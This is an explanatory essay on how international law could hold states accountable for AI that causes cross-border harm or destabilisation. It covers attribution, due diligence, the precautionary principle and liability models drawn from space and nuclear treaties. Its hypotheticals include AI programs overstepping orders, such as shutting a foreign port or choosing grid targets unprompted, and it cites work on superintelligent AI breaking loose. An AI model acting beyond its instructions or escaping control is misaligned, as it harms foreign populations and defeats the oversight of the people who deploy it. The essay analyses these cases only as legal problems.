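# Holding states accountable for harmful or destabilising AI: proposals for international regulation

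## What it means to hold a state accountable for AI

Holding a state accountable for artificial intelligence means making its government answer to other countries when an AI system causes damage abroad or upsets relations between states. The government may have used the system itself, backed whoever did, or failed to control a company on its territory. The general law on wrongful acts by states long predates AI and applies to it. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, notes that United Nations talks on AI weapons have reaffirmed that a state remains responsible for the AI it deploys in armed conflict. Much of the rest of the discussion, from inspections of data centres to compensation funds, concerns proposals that governments have not adopted.

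### The four parts of accountability

Political scientists use the word "accountability" more strictly than politicians do. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines it as a relationship in which some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in the *Introduction* to a Cambridge study of democratic accountability, also includes assigning causality and responsibility for the facts. Holding a state accountable for AI therefore requires a rule that binds the state, a way to establish what happened, a link from those facts to the state, and a consequence.

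Suppose a country's power grid fails after what looks like an AI-run cyberattack. If no rule forbids the attack, the victim has no legal claim. Even if a rule exists, the victim may be unable to tell an attack from a software fault, or may trace the attack only to a rented server. And if it proves that another government was responsible, that government can ignore the finding unless there are consequences.

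Grant and Keohane exclude the unilateral use of force from accountability, though it is often called that. A state that bombs another on its own judgement constrains it, but the two have no agreed standard and no agreed right to judge. This exclusion is awkward for international law, where an injured state often has no court to go to and has to react by itself. A countermeasure (an otherwise unlawful act that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer comply) is an intermediate case, because the victim acts alone but in response to the breach of an existing obligation. It seems fair to count it as a consequence, though a weak one where the wrongdoer is the stronger party.

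Accountability in this sense also comes after the event. Requiring a company to obtain permission before it builds a powerful AI system is a check on power, while penalising it for building one without permission is accountability, even if the penalty works mainly by deterring companies beforehand.

The main statement of the general law of state responsibility is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. This law covers when a state has broken an international obligation and what it then owes. Under article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The state must then stop the breach, if it is continuing, and make full reparation for the injury. The articles deliberately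 leave the content of the obligations to other law, and they create no body to find the facts. For AI, these missing parts are harder to supply than what the articles already provide.

The rule may come from custom, meaning the settled practice that states accept as law, or from a treaty, a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Governments also endorse many principles, declarations and pledges that do not legally bind them, known as soft law. The distinction between legal and political commitments decided one of the arguments in the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, a case between Nicaragua and the United States. Nicaragua's revolutionary government had told the Organization of American States in 1979 that it planned free elections. The Court called this an "essentially political pledge" and found no legal commitment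 in it. Similarly, a government that signs a declaration on safe AI and then ignores it may embarrass itself, perhaps badly, without breaking the law.

"Attribution" has two meanings, which causes confusion. In law, it means treating an act as the act of a state. In security work, it means the factual finding of who carried out an operation. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) splits the factual finding for AI-run cyber operations into three: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Proving one does not prove the others. Code fingerprints and server records might show whose system acted. To show who deployed it, the scheme calls for a documented authorisation that identifies the unit or commander, but the accused state would normally hold that document. The complexity of machine-learning models can add to the difficulty, and Marques (2026),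 in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, describes it as a new legal problem for states that use them in cyber operations.

Accountability can fail even when all four parts exist on paper. UN experts have called on states to suspend transfers of arms, including those with AI, for use in Gaza. Zigane finds that states are still reluctant to restrict such weapons, and attributes this to alliances, military ties and the money in the arms trade.

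### Three routes to a state

**The state's own organs use the AI.** For example, State A's navy might run an AI program that searches foreign networks for weaknesses. The program might then shut down the cargo system of a port in State B, though no officer told it to.

The conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, is the conduct of the state, even when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. A program is not an organ, and the International Law Commission ties every act of a state to some action or omission by human beings, but human beings deploy the program. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* treats that deployment as the act that triggers responsibility. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) similarly argues that once a state organ fields the system, it makes no difference what executed the individual action. On this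 view, autonomy complicates the separate question of whether any particular officer is to blame. The state's responsibility may also begin before deployment. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* extends the analysis to states that fail, while developing or buying a system, to ensure that it complies with international law.

**The state directs or supports a private actor.** An intelligence service in State C pays a private hacking firm and gives it an AI model. The firm uses the model to wipe the records of a bank in State D.

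If the service chose the bank and ordered the attack, State C is responsible for the attack. If the service only supplied money and tools, State C's responsibility for the attack is much less certain. In the 1986 judgment on the contras, rebels whom the United States armed and financed against Nicaragua's government, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of them. It did not hold the United States responsible for everything they did, because that would have required "effective control" of the operations in question. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, "overall control", in the case of Duško Tadić. Zigane prefers the looser test for AI, arguing that opaque algorithms make it extremely difficult to prove that a government directed a particular violation. The difficulty is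 real, but as the International Law Commission pointed out, the tribunal was trying individuals for crimes and had no mandate to rule on the responsibility of states.

A state's ownership of a company does not by itself make the company's acts the state's. They are treated as the state's if the company exercises public powers or the government uses its control to bring about the particular result. A government's shareholding in an AI developer would therefore not be enough on its own to make the developer's conduct the state's.

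**The state fails to control a developer on its territory.** A company in State E sells access to a powerful model. Customers use it to break into hospital networks in State F. State F's government sends the evidence to the responsible ministry in State E, which does nothing for three months.

Here the conduct in question is the ministry's inaction, so nobody needs to show that the company acted for the state. The International Law Commission gives the example of private individuals seizing an embassy. The host state is responsible for any failure to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it, but not for the seizure itself. *The Attribution of Omissions* (Schmid and Erceiş, 2023) compares states' submissions on international law in cyberspace and concludes that attributing a failure to act is far more straightforward than governments seem to realise. The difficulty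 lies instead in establishing what State E ought to have done. That depends on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm to other states.

### What a government could control

A few technical terms help in understanding why so many proposals treat control of a developer as feasible. An AI model gets its abilities in a *training run*, in which computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers using large amounts of data. *Compute* is the processing power this takes, and specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation, and regulators commonly measure a model's size by the total number of FLOP used to train it. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest current level of general capability, so a model can lose that status when more capable ones appear.

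A training run of 10^26 operations (FLOP) would take about 3,200 years on one chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, or about two months on 20,000 such chips running perfectly. A government looking for a project of that size can find its buildings, its heavy electricity use and, usually, a supplier with a customer list.

Luo (2026) proposes a version of due diligence that relies on cloud and compute providers. These providers can identify their customers, keep records, monitor certain uses and cut off access in defined cases, so a state could meet its own duty by regulating them. The providers themselves would not owe a general duty under international law. The approach is limited because compute measures the size of an effort, not its purpose, and even a modest system can cause damage across a border if misused.

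### Harm and destabilisation

Harm here means damage to people, property or systems in another country. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a wide range of cases. At the small end is an Australian mayor who considered suing the American company OpenAI after its chatbot, ChatGPT, falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. In the middle is a medical chatbot, built by a Southeast Asian firm on an American model, that gives patients wrong information. At the far end are AI systems that start or escalate a military conflict. Few people would see the mayor's case as a matter between governments, and it never reached a judgment even between private parties. But in each case one can at least ask who was hurt, and how.

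Destabilisation is a vaguer term than harm. It covers AI that interferes with elections, feeds an arms race or speeds up military escalation, and it may involve no physical damage. It is hard to call unlawful mainly because few international rules prohibit it. The lack of damage is not generally the obstacle, because the International Law Commission is clear that a state can breach some obligations without injuring anyone, for example by failing to pass a law it had promised by treaty to pass.

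Customary law forbids a state from coercively intervening in another state's affairs. According to Benincasa (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Disinformation and International Law*, a disinformation campaign counts as coercive only if it affects a sovereign function, such as an election, and leads the target state to do something it would not willingly have done. A fake video that persuades a voter has deceived that voter, but it has not necessarily coerced the state. Benincasa reports that governments disagree about whether such campaigns can be coercive: Poland and New Zealand accept that broad campaigns can be, Germany looks at scale and effects, and Canada and Finland do not think coercion is possible in this context. When the paper was published, no state had directly alleged that such a campaign violated international law.

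Researchers at Lancaster University are more confident. They acknowledge that no specific international rule covers election interference, but regard the ban on intervention as a firm basis for treating AI-generated disinformation as unlawful. They may be right about what the law should be, but governments' own statements differ too much to show that this is already the law. Lipovský, who examines whether the ban on intervention suits such campaigns, cites Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election on the basis of foreign interference. That was a remedy under Romania's own law and imposed nothing on a foreign state, so even this drastic case need not settle the question.

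The gap in the law is clearer for arms racing. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice declined to consider the American complaint that Nicaragua had armed itself excessively, because international law limits a state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted. Building military AI faster than one's rivals therefore does not in itself breach international law. To prohibit it, states would have to agree to a rule, most likely by treaty.

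Responsibility for faster escalation is even harder to assign. Two neighbouring states might each lawfully buy AI that cuts the time their commanders have to decide, and each purchase might make the other side more nervous. If a border clash then ran out of control, the existing rules on the use of force would apply to the fighting but not to the years of purchases that had made the escalation likely.

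### Wrongs and damage

Responsibility for a wrong is different from liability for damage. If State A's navy unlawfully attacks a port, State A is responsible and must stop the attack and repair the injury. If State A instead uses an AI system to manage shipping, takes every reasonable precaution and breaks no rule, but the system fails and damages the same port, State A has committed no wrong. It might still have to pay for the damage if a treaty or some other rule required it to, which is known as liability without fault.

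The International Law Commission decades ago separated state responsibility for wrongful acts from liability for harm caused by lawful activities. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) recounts that Roberto Ago, who shaped the work on state responsibility, thought that harm from activities such as spaceflight and nuclear power rested on an entirely different basis and deserved its own study. The Commission took up the subject in 1978. Julio Barbosa, one of its later rapporteurs, at first wanted states to be strictly liable. After opponents objected that the activities were lawful, he suggested instead that the state answer for failures of due diligence and the operator pay for the damage even if there was no wrongdoing.

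Liability without fault spares victims of AI harm from having to show that a government was careless, which is the hardest point to prove when systems are opaque. It does little to stop a state that is content to pay and carry on, and it suits destabilisation poorly, because destabilisation may cause no damage that can be valued in money.

### The evidence

No single kind of evidence covers all four parts of accountability. Treaties, judgments and legal argument can establish what a state owes, and sometimes how a court would reason, but not whether a powerful government would obey. A draft treaty shows that an idea can be put into workable language, but it has no legal force. National statutes are binding only under the law of the country that passed them.

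Engineering studies can test whether a method of counting chips or checking a training run works, but not whether governments would let inspectors in. Arguments about deterrence depend on guesses about what leaders fear. The history of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties shows what states actually did over decades, though the comparison needs care because a model can be copied in a way that a missile cannot. Real AI incidents, including those of 2026, show how governments behave in practice, but there are few of them and the decisive facts are often secret. Negotiating records show what governments will accept in public. However, a government may sign an agreement it does not intend to keep, or refuse one that it would accept after the first serious accident.

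## What existing international law requires of states

No AI-specific treaty sets out when a state is responsible for damage that AI causes in another country, so responsibility depends on older, general rules. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* describes a prevailing consensus among states that the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict govern military AI throughout its life cycle, because those rules apply whatever technology a state uses. What the rules require in a particular case is less clear, and a hypothetical case helps to test them.

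A company in State A develops an AI model that is good at finding flaws in industrial software. A program running on this model enters the control systems of State B's electricity grid and wrecks four large transformers. Two million people lose power, some of them for nine days, and several patients die at home when their breathing machines stop. State B's chances of holding State A responsible under international law depend heavily on who was running the program.

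### State A's military ran the program

If a military cyber unit of State A ran the program, articles 4 and 7 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility attribute the unit's conduct to State A, even if the unit went beyond its orders.

Bérénice Boutin notes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that the 2001 articles attribute human conduct to states. If the operator only watched while the program chose the grid, the method and the moment, it is not obvious which human conduct caused the damage. Boutin looks for it further up the chain of command. A soldier who uses image recognition as a visual aid still makes the decision himself. A soldier who supervises an automatic air-defence system, with seconds to abort and little idea of what is happening, does not really decide anything, so the relevant conduct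 is that of the people who activated the system and set its limits. Programs that recommend targets faster than anyone can check them fall between these two cases. For these, Boutin would rely on the conduct of the operator or of the commanders who adopted the system, depending on how much control the operator actually had.

She also considers treating a very advanced AI as itself an agent of the state under article 8, but finds this problematic because it implies that the machine has some legal or moral standing. She concludes that AI creates no "responsibility gap" for states, whatever its effect on the prosecution of individuals. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, similarly but more directly argues that military AI raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility. The difference hardly matters for State B, since on either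 view somebody in State A's chain of command released the program onto foreign networks.

State B must still name a rule that State A broke. The obvious candidate is the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, since many governments accept that a cyber operation can breach it if its effects resemble those of a conventional attack. State A's best defence is probably that it made a mistake.

Marques notes that states accused of unlawful force have often pleaded misunderstanding or operational error. Because a state's intention may be impossible to establish when opaque systems are involved, he argues that legal judgments should rest on effects instead. That would help State B, but governments have not clearly accepted this approach. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after the ship's crew mistook it for an attacking fighter. The United States suggested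 that it might not be legally responsible if it had mistakenly believed it was under attack, and several other governments seemed to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic has tentatively accepted such a defence for on-the-spot reactions, provided the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable. The Charter can also be read more strictly, because it recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", not if a state believes that one has occurred.

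Suppose that State A's unit had deployed the program defensively, with permission to strike back at the source of any attack. How reasonable the mistake was would then depend on what went wrong:

- **A flaw.** The program had seen too few examples of ordinary network traffic and took a routine scan by State B's grid operator for an attack. State A would have to show that it used good data and tested the program in realistic conditions. It should carry that burden, since it holds the records.
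- **Sabotage.** A third country had secretly tampered with the training data. State A might plead *force majeure* under article 23, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to comply. The excuse is unavailable if the state helped to bring the situation about or accepted the risk of it. Tampering with training data is a well-known form of attack, so a state that did not guard against it would struggle.
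- **Two systems reacting to each other.** State B's grid had its own automated defences, and each program treated the other's response as an escalation. Both governments might have tested their programs carefully in isolation. That looks less and less reasonable as more states deploy such systems and can expect them to meet.

A careful government would also try to hack its own system and test it against rival systems before using it. It is unclear whether the law already requires this.

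### Duties before deployment

State A may have broken the law before the program ran. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to "ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict, and article 36 of their first Additional Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful. Boutin derives a duty of "compliance by design" from these rules. Under this duty, a state must build its legal obligations into a military system from the start, question its suppliers and test what it buys. If a system cannot comply, for instance because nobody can reduce a judgement about proportionate harm to code, the state must stop or redesign it. Continuing without doing so would itself be a wrongful failure of diligence.

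In *'Handle with Care'*, Coco and Dias (2024) also apply these duties to AI, but they think a state breaches the duty to ensure respect only if an actual violation follows. They base this on the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia, which held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. The disagreement seems to depend on how each rule is worded. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be prohibited, so a state that skips this review breaks the rule even if nobody ever fires the weapon. Boutin's argument is therefore strongest for Article 36 and weaker for duties of prevention.

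Even article 36 has limited reach. The United States has not joined the Additional Protocol, although it reviews weapons under its own policy. States also choose how they review weapons and need not publish the results, so State B would rarely learn that a review had been poor.

### State A helped someone else

Suppose a hacking group ran the program, and State A's intelligence service had given the group money and access to the model. Under article 8, the group's conduct counts as State A's if the group acted on State A's instructions or under its direction or control.

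The test for control is "effective control", which comes from the Nicaragua case. It is demanding, and even American help in selecting the contras' targets and planning their operations would not have met it. In the Bosnian case, the Court kept this test for state responsibility rather than adopt the looser "overall control" test. It also required the state to have controlled each operation in question, not just the group in general.

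State B will probably fail to prove that State A had control. Payments and login records prove only that State A supported the hackers. If the program acted autonomously, even the hackers may have had little control over the act, which would make State A's control harder to prove.

Instructions offer a better chance of attributing the attack to the state. Suppose an officer told the group to "cause trouble for State B's energy sector" and the program selected the transformers as its target. For agents who overstep their instructions, the International Law Commission suggests asking whether the conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Wrecking transformers looks incidental to that instruction, but it would not if the officer had asked only for copies of maintenance plans.

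State A could also become responsible for the attack afterwards if, under article 11, it acknowledged the attack and adopted it as its own. Iran became responsible for the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 when its leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it. State A would not become responsible if a minister merely congratulated the hackers.

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* states that the actions of AI agents (programs that pursue goals without continuous supervision) are "not directly attributable to a state". This is a fair description of an agent run by a private customer, but it is too sweeping for one run by a government's own unit.

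If State B cannot attribute the attack to State A, it can still bring a claim over State A's support for the attackers. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice treated arming and training the contras as a use of force, and merely funding them as unlawful intervention. No court has decided whether giving a group access to a capable AI model is more like arming it or funding it. A claim over support is easier to win, but it would make State A responsible for its help, not automatically for all the damage the attack caused.

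Under article 16, a state that helps another state commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful if the assisting state had committed it. Boutin gives the example of a state that sends an ally AI-generated targets on the understanding that people will verify them. If the ally strikes without proper checks, the supplier may not expect the first mistake, but after several it knows what it is assisting. However, according to the Commission's commentary, the supplier must also give the aid with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. Read strictly, this requirement protects a government that knew of the misuse but did not want it.

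Boutin also argues that the Arms Trade Treaty covers military AI as a component of weapons, and that states must therefore assess the risk before exporting it and refuse if they know it will be used to commit war crimes. The argument works for targeting software, but it applies much less easily to a general-purpose model that anyone can rent online.

### State A failed to control the company

In the most likely version of the case, an ordinary paying customer ran the program. The customer may have been a criminal, or may have asked for a harmless security check and the program went wrong. State A did not attack anyone, so State B has to argue that State A should have prevented the attack, which is a due diligence claim.

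Such claims date back at least to the American Civil War, when a private shipyard near Liverpool built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy and the British government let it sail despite American warnings. Arbitrators in Geneva found in 1872 that Britain had failed to use due diligence. They rejected the excuse that British law gave the government too little power to act, so a state that has never passed a law on AI would have difficulty using that as a defence.

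The *Trail Smelter* arbitration extended the idea to pollution. A privately owned smelter in British Columbia had been sending sulphur dioxide over farmland in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing.

In 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. The Court would not presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory. But because Albania controlled access to the evidence, the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. State B would need the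 same allowance, since the company's logs and the ministry's files are all in State A.

Coco and Dias treat the duty in the Corfu Channel case and the no-harm rule as separate obligations, though the two often overlap:

| | Corfu Channel duty | No-harm rule |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The state knew, or should have known, of the act | A risk of significant harm, including a small chance of disaster |
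| What it covers | Acts contrary to another state's rights | Significant harm across a border, even from lawful activity |
| When a state breaches it | When the act takes place | When harm has occurred and the state does not compensate the victim |

The last entry is questionable because it combines a duty to prevent harm with a duty to pay for it, and a state can breach the first without proven damage. In 2015 the Court held that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully by building a road along the Nicaraguan border without first assessing the environmental impact, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. If the same reasoning applied to AI, State A could be in breach for never having examined the risks of a dangerous model.

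The main weakness in this line of argument is that the no-harm rule may not apply to AI. Nearly all the modern cases concern the environment, and the International Law Commission limited its articles on prevention to physical effects. Coco and Dias reply that the rule first developed in disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, and that state practice already recognises some non-physical harm. They would apply it to AI-driven disinformation. State B does not need the rule to extend that far, because burnt-out transformers are physical damage, but it still has to persuade a court that running a computer program is a use of territory comparable to running a smelter.

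### How much care is enough

State A is not in breach merely because the grid failed. The International Court of Justice explained in a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay that due diligence includes enforcing the rules and supervising private operators, as well as passing laws. A state that passed a strict licensing statute but had no inspectors would therefore not meet its duty of due diligence.

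Two advisory opinions on climate change have since made the standard more precise, one from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in 2024 and one from the International Court of Justice in July 2025. According to a commentary from Columbia Law School, both insisted that courts judge due diligence objectively, so a state cannot decide for itself what is enough. Courts consider factors including scientific and technological information, international rules and standards, and the risk of harm. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but other courts tend to follow them. If courts applied this approach to AI, voluntary safety standards might gain some legal weight, because a judge could use them to assess what a reasonable government would have done.

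The standard also rises with the danger and the state's capacity. A rich country with leading AI laboratories and its own testing institute owes more than a small country where a foreign firm rents some servers. Coco and Dias add that no state can plead complete incapacity, because each must acquire the minimum government machinery the duty requires.

Their 2021 list of suitable measures includes impact assessments throughout a system's life, checks on training data, tests in unfamiliar conditions and continued human oversight. They also suggest that states should avoid machine-learning systems whose outputs nobody can explain, and perhaps return to older, rule-based programs. No government with a large AI industry behaves as if it were under such an obligation, so this suggestion can hardly be customary law and is best read as advice.

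State B's claim depends heavily on what the responsible ministry in State A had been told. Suppose the company's testers found six weeks before the blackout that the model could take over grid software, and the ministry filed their report without reading it. State A then had the information and the means to act, so State B has a strong claim.

Without that report, State A will say that nobody could have foreseen this sequence of exploits. Just Security acknowledges that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, and that agents may act unpredictably. Coco and Dias argue, in the context of human rights, that governments are on notice because they already know AI is unpredictable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* makes a related argument about American negligence law, that developers should not escape liability just because the path from their system to the injury was novel or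 obscure. This argument is only an analogy here because it concerns domestic law.

It is more sensible to ask whether State A should have foreseen the kind of harm than to apply the argument from notice literally, because that would make every AI failure foreseeable, from a wrong invoice to a national blackout. State A did not need to predict which transformers would burn. It needed only to foresee that a model built to find flaws in industrial software might help someone break into a power grid, and it seems hard to deny that it should have.

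However, foreseeability triggers the duty without proving that State A breached it. This claim would fail if State A had required testing before release, checked the company's safeguards and acted quickly on reports of misuse, even if a customer had evaded those safeguards. State B could then seek compensation only under a rule that requires payment without fault.

State A is also better placed if the company had published the model for anyone to download and the customer ran it in State C. The attack would then have come from State C's territory, so the Corfu Channel duty falls most naturally on State C. It is an open question whether State A failed to exercise due diligence by allowing publication, and the question is important for models that anyone can copy.

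### Reparation and causation

Article 30 requires a state to stop its wrongful act and, if circumstances require, offer guarantees against repetition. Article 31 requires it to make full reparation. This means restoring the earlier situation as far as possible and paying for the remaining damage, with an apology or formal acknowledgement for injury that neither can repair. These duties are fairly straightforward to apply if State A's cyber unit caused the blackout. State A must shut the program down, remove any access it still has to State B's networks, and pay compensation for the transformers, the economic losses and the deaths.

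If State A only failed to supervise the company, causation becomes a serious obstacle to compensation. In the Bosnian case, the Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded no compensation because it could not conclude that action by Serbia would have prevented the genocide. State A would similarly argue that the customer would have used another company's model.

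The Court was more generous to the claimant in 2022, when it decided what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Uganda had to show that particular injuries in the Congolese district of Ituri did not result from its failures. But Uganda had been an occupying power in Ituri, unlike State A, which has not occupied any territory.

State B has to show that the program did the damage and that some particular measure would have prevented it, such as an order to close the customer's account after the first complaint. It does not have to explain why the program chose those transformers, so the model's opacity is a smaller problem than it first appears. The evidence is in account records and correspondence, which people can read, but it is difficult to get State A to hand them over.

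### Precaution and the risk of extinction

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They say this duty applies well before any damage occurs, because reparation would be useless after extinction.

Experts disagree on how likely AI is to cause extinction, but most accept that the probability is not zero. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures where serious and irreversible harm is possible. Druzin and colleagues contend that this is a general principle of international law and that it extends beyond the environment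 to any existential risk. They combine it with the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them, to derive a positive duty to regulate AI developers.

The first objection concerns the legal status of precaution, which states have disputed for decades. The European Union has argued that it is a rule of customary law, while the United States prefers to call it an "approach". In 2011 a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal saw a trend towards customary status, which implies that precaution had not yet reached it. The 2025 climate opinion includes precaution among the considerations that shape due diligence. That helps Druzin and colleagues, but it gives precaution less weight than an independent obligation would have. The science on climate change is also far more settled than the science on the dangers of AI.

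The right to life makes up for some of this weakness. Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, so they would be hard to apply to State B's dead patients, who were in another country. This limit matters much less for extinction, because a state that allows a company to endanger all of humanity also endangers its own residents. But these treaties bind only the states that join them, and China, where several leading developers are based, has signed but never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights.

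It is also unclear what the duty would require. A principle against using uncertainty as an excuse for delay does not specify whether a government should test, license or ban models. A government could argue that slowing AI would cause deaths by delaying medical advances.

Other papers use the same legal materials to call for new action. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* (Truby) draws on due diligence, the prevention of cross-border harm and the protection of life to argue for a coordinated international emergency plan. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology leaders' own warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Those warnings might also matter in court, since a government can hardly claim it had no notice when its leading companies have publicly described their products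 as dangerous.

A duty to assess the risks of AI is easier to defend than a duty to stop development altogether, which would need a much clearer basis than precaution now provides, and probably a treaty. If a court were willing to apply environmental precedents such as the Costa Rican road case and the climate opinions to software, a state that hosts frontier developers would have difficulty showing due diligence if it had never assessed whether their models could cause mass deaths abroad.

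## Proposals to make states pay for cross-border AI damage

If State A took every reasonable precaution before the customer's program wrecked State B's transformers, it owes nothing under the rules on wrongful acts, and State B must bear the loss.

Supporters of liability without fault think this is unfair, because State A gets the taxes and jobs from its AI industry while State B bears part of the risk. In an earlier draft on lawful but dangerous activities, the International Law Commission accepted that the victim "should not be left to bear the entire loss". Another argument is that a state that pays for every accident has a reason to consider whether a risky activity is worth allowing at all, as well as whether its own precautions are adequate.

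### The space treaty and Cosmos 954

States have accepted this kind of liability at least once. The UN General Assembly's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), or Space Liability Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. For damage to another state's spacecraft in orbit, the launching state pays only if it was at fault.

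The Convention does not cap compensation, which must restore victims to the condition they would have been in without the damage. The launching state can escape liability only to the extent that the claimant's side was grossly negligent or meant to cause the damage. The victim's government can bring the claim without first going through the launching state's courts. If a year of diplomacy fails, either side can demand a three-member claims commission, but its award is binding only if both sides have agreed to that.

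The best-known claim concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor. It broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. According to the statement of claim in the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally. Soldiers and nuclear officials searched for debris until October.

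The operation cost almost C$14 million. Canada asked for C$6,041,174.70, which, according to *After the Fall*, covered only spending beyond what the same staff and equipment would have cost anyway. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a little over a fifth of the full cost. The settlement did not expressly acknowledge legal liability.

It is encouraging that the Soviet Union paid Canada during the Cold War without a court order, but the facts were unusually easy to establish. Moscow had notified the United Nations of the launch, one fragment had Cyrillic lettering on it, and Soviet representatives admitted that the debris was theirs. Canada still waited more than three years for half of what it had claimed. If an AI system brought down a state's power grid, that state would probably have neither an admission nor wreckage to examine, and even under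 absolute liability it would have to prove whose system did the damage.

Canada also argued that absolute liability for very dangerous activities had become a general principle of law, which would bind states even without a treaty. The settlement did not resolve that question, so it is weak support for applying the principle to AI.

### Nuclear accidents and the 2006 principles

For nuclear power, governments mostly made the plant operator liable and backed it with public money. The Paris Convention of 1960, described in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021), directs all claims to the operator of the plant where the accident happened, a rule lawyers call channelling. The operator must carry insurance and pays without proof of fault, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Victims generally sue in the country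 where the accident happened.

Together with a supplementary convention signed in Brussels, the revised rules provide at least €1.5 billion for each accident, in three layers:

- The operator's insurance or other security covers at least the first €700 million.
- The state where the plant stands adds up to €500 million.
- All the parties to the Brussels convention together add up to €300 million.

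A country may cap its operators' liability at the minimum, set a higher cap or leave liability unlimited. The state must cover the first layer if the insurance is unavailable or falls short. A government can therefore have to pay for an accident even if it did nothing wrong, but only after the operator and its insurers.

Governments agreed on these amounts in 2004, but they did not take effect until January 2022. Insurers caused part of the delay because they were uneasy about covering environmental restoration and injury claims made up to thirty years after an accident. The sixteen countries due to be parties had 105 of the world's 442 operating reactors. The United States, Canada and Japan belong to a different convention.

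The International Law Commission's *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) extend much of this design to any lawful activity that risks significant harm across a border. Under the principles, states should ensure "prompt and adequate compensation" for victims, make the operator liable without proof of fault, require it to have insurance and, where appropriate, set up an industry fund. If these measures do not provide enough compensation, the state where the activity takes place should ensure that additional money is available. Foreign victims should have remedies as good as those of local victims, and access to the information they need to bring a claim.

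If State A applied the UN General Assembly's *Principles on the allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) to AI, hospitals in State B harmed by a State A company's AI could sue the company in State A's courts without proving negligence. State A would have to find the money if the company could not pay. But State A has no obligation to follow the principles. In the resolution containing them, governments only took note of the text and commended it to one another.

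### Adapting these models to AI

Tran examines what could carry over from these regimes. Strict liability suits opaque systems, though it may be unfair to developers who could not have prevented the harm. Channelling liability gives victims one party to sue, but that party may be a small company that cannot pay. A common fund can compensate people even when nobody can trace the harm to a particular company, provided someone pays into it. Sharing losses between countries would help with the largest disasters, but rivalry between the United States and China makes it the hardest part to negotiate. Tran expects an effective system to combine these elements but does not design an institution.

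The analysis also covers the no-fault scheme that international bodies set up for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines. It paid people in poor countries and conflict zones without requiring them to sue, and protected manufacturers from claims in dozens of legal systems. Governments could justify backing it because they urgently wanted people vaccinated. AI companies mostly develop their products for profit, so under a publicly funded scheme taxpayers might bear the losses while shareholders keep the gains. Tran finds the case for public money stronger where a government deploys the system itself or develops it in partnership with a company. That seems right, and the argument would apply to much military and public-sector AI.

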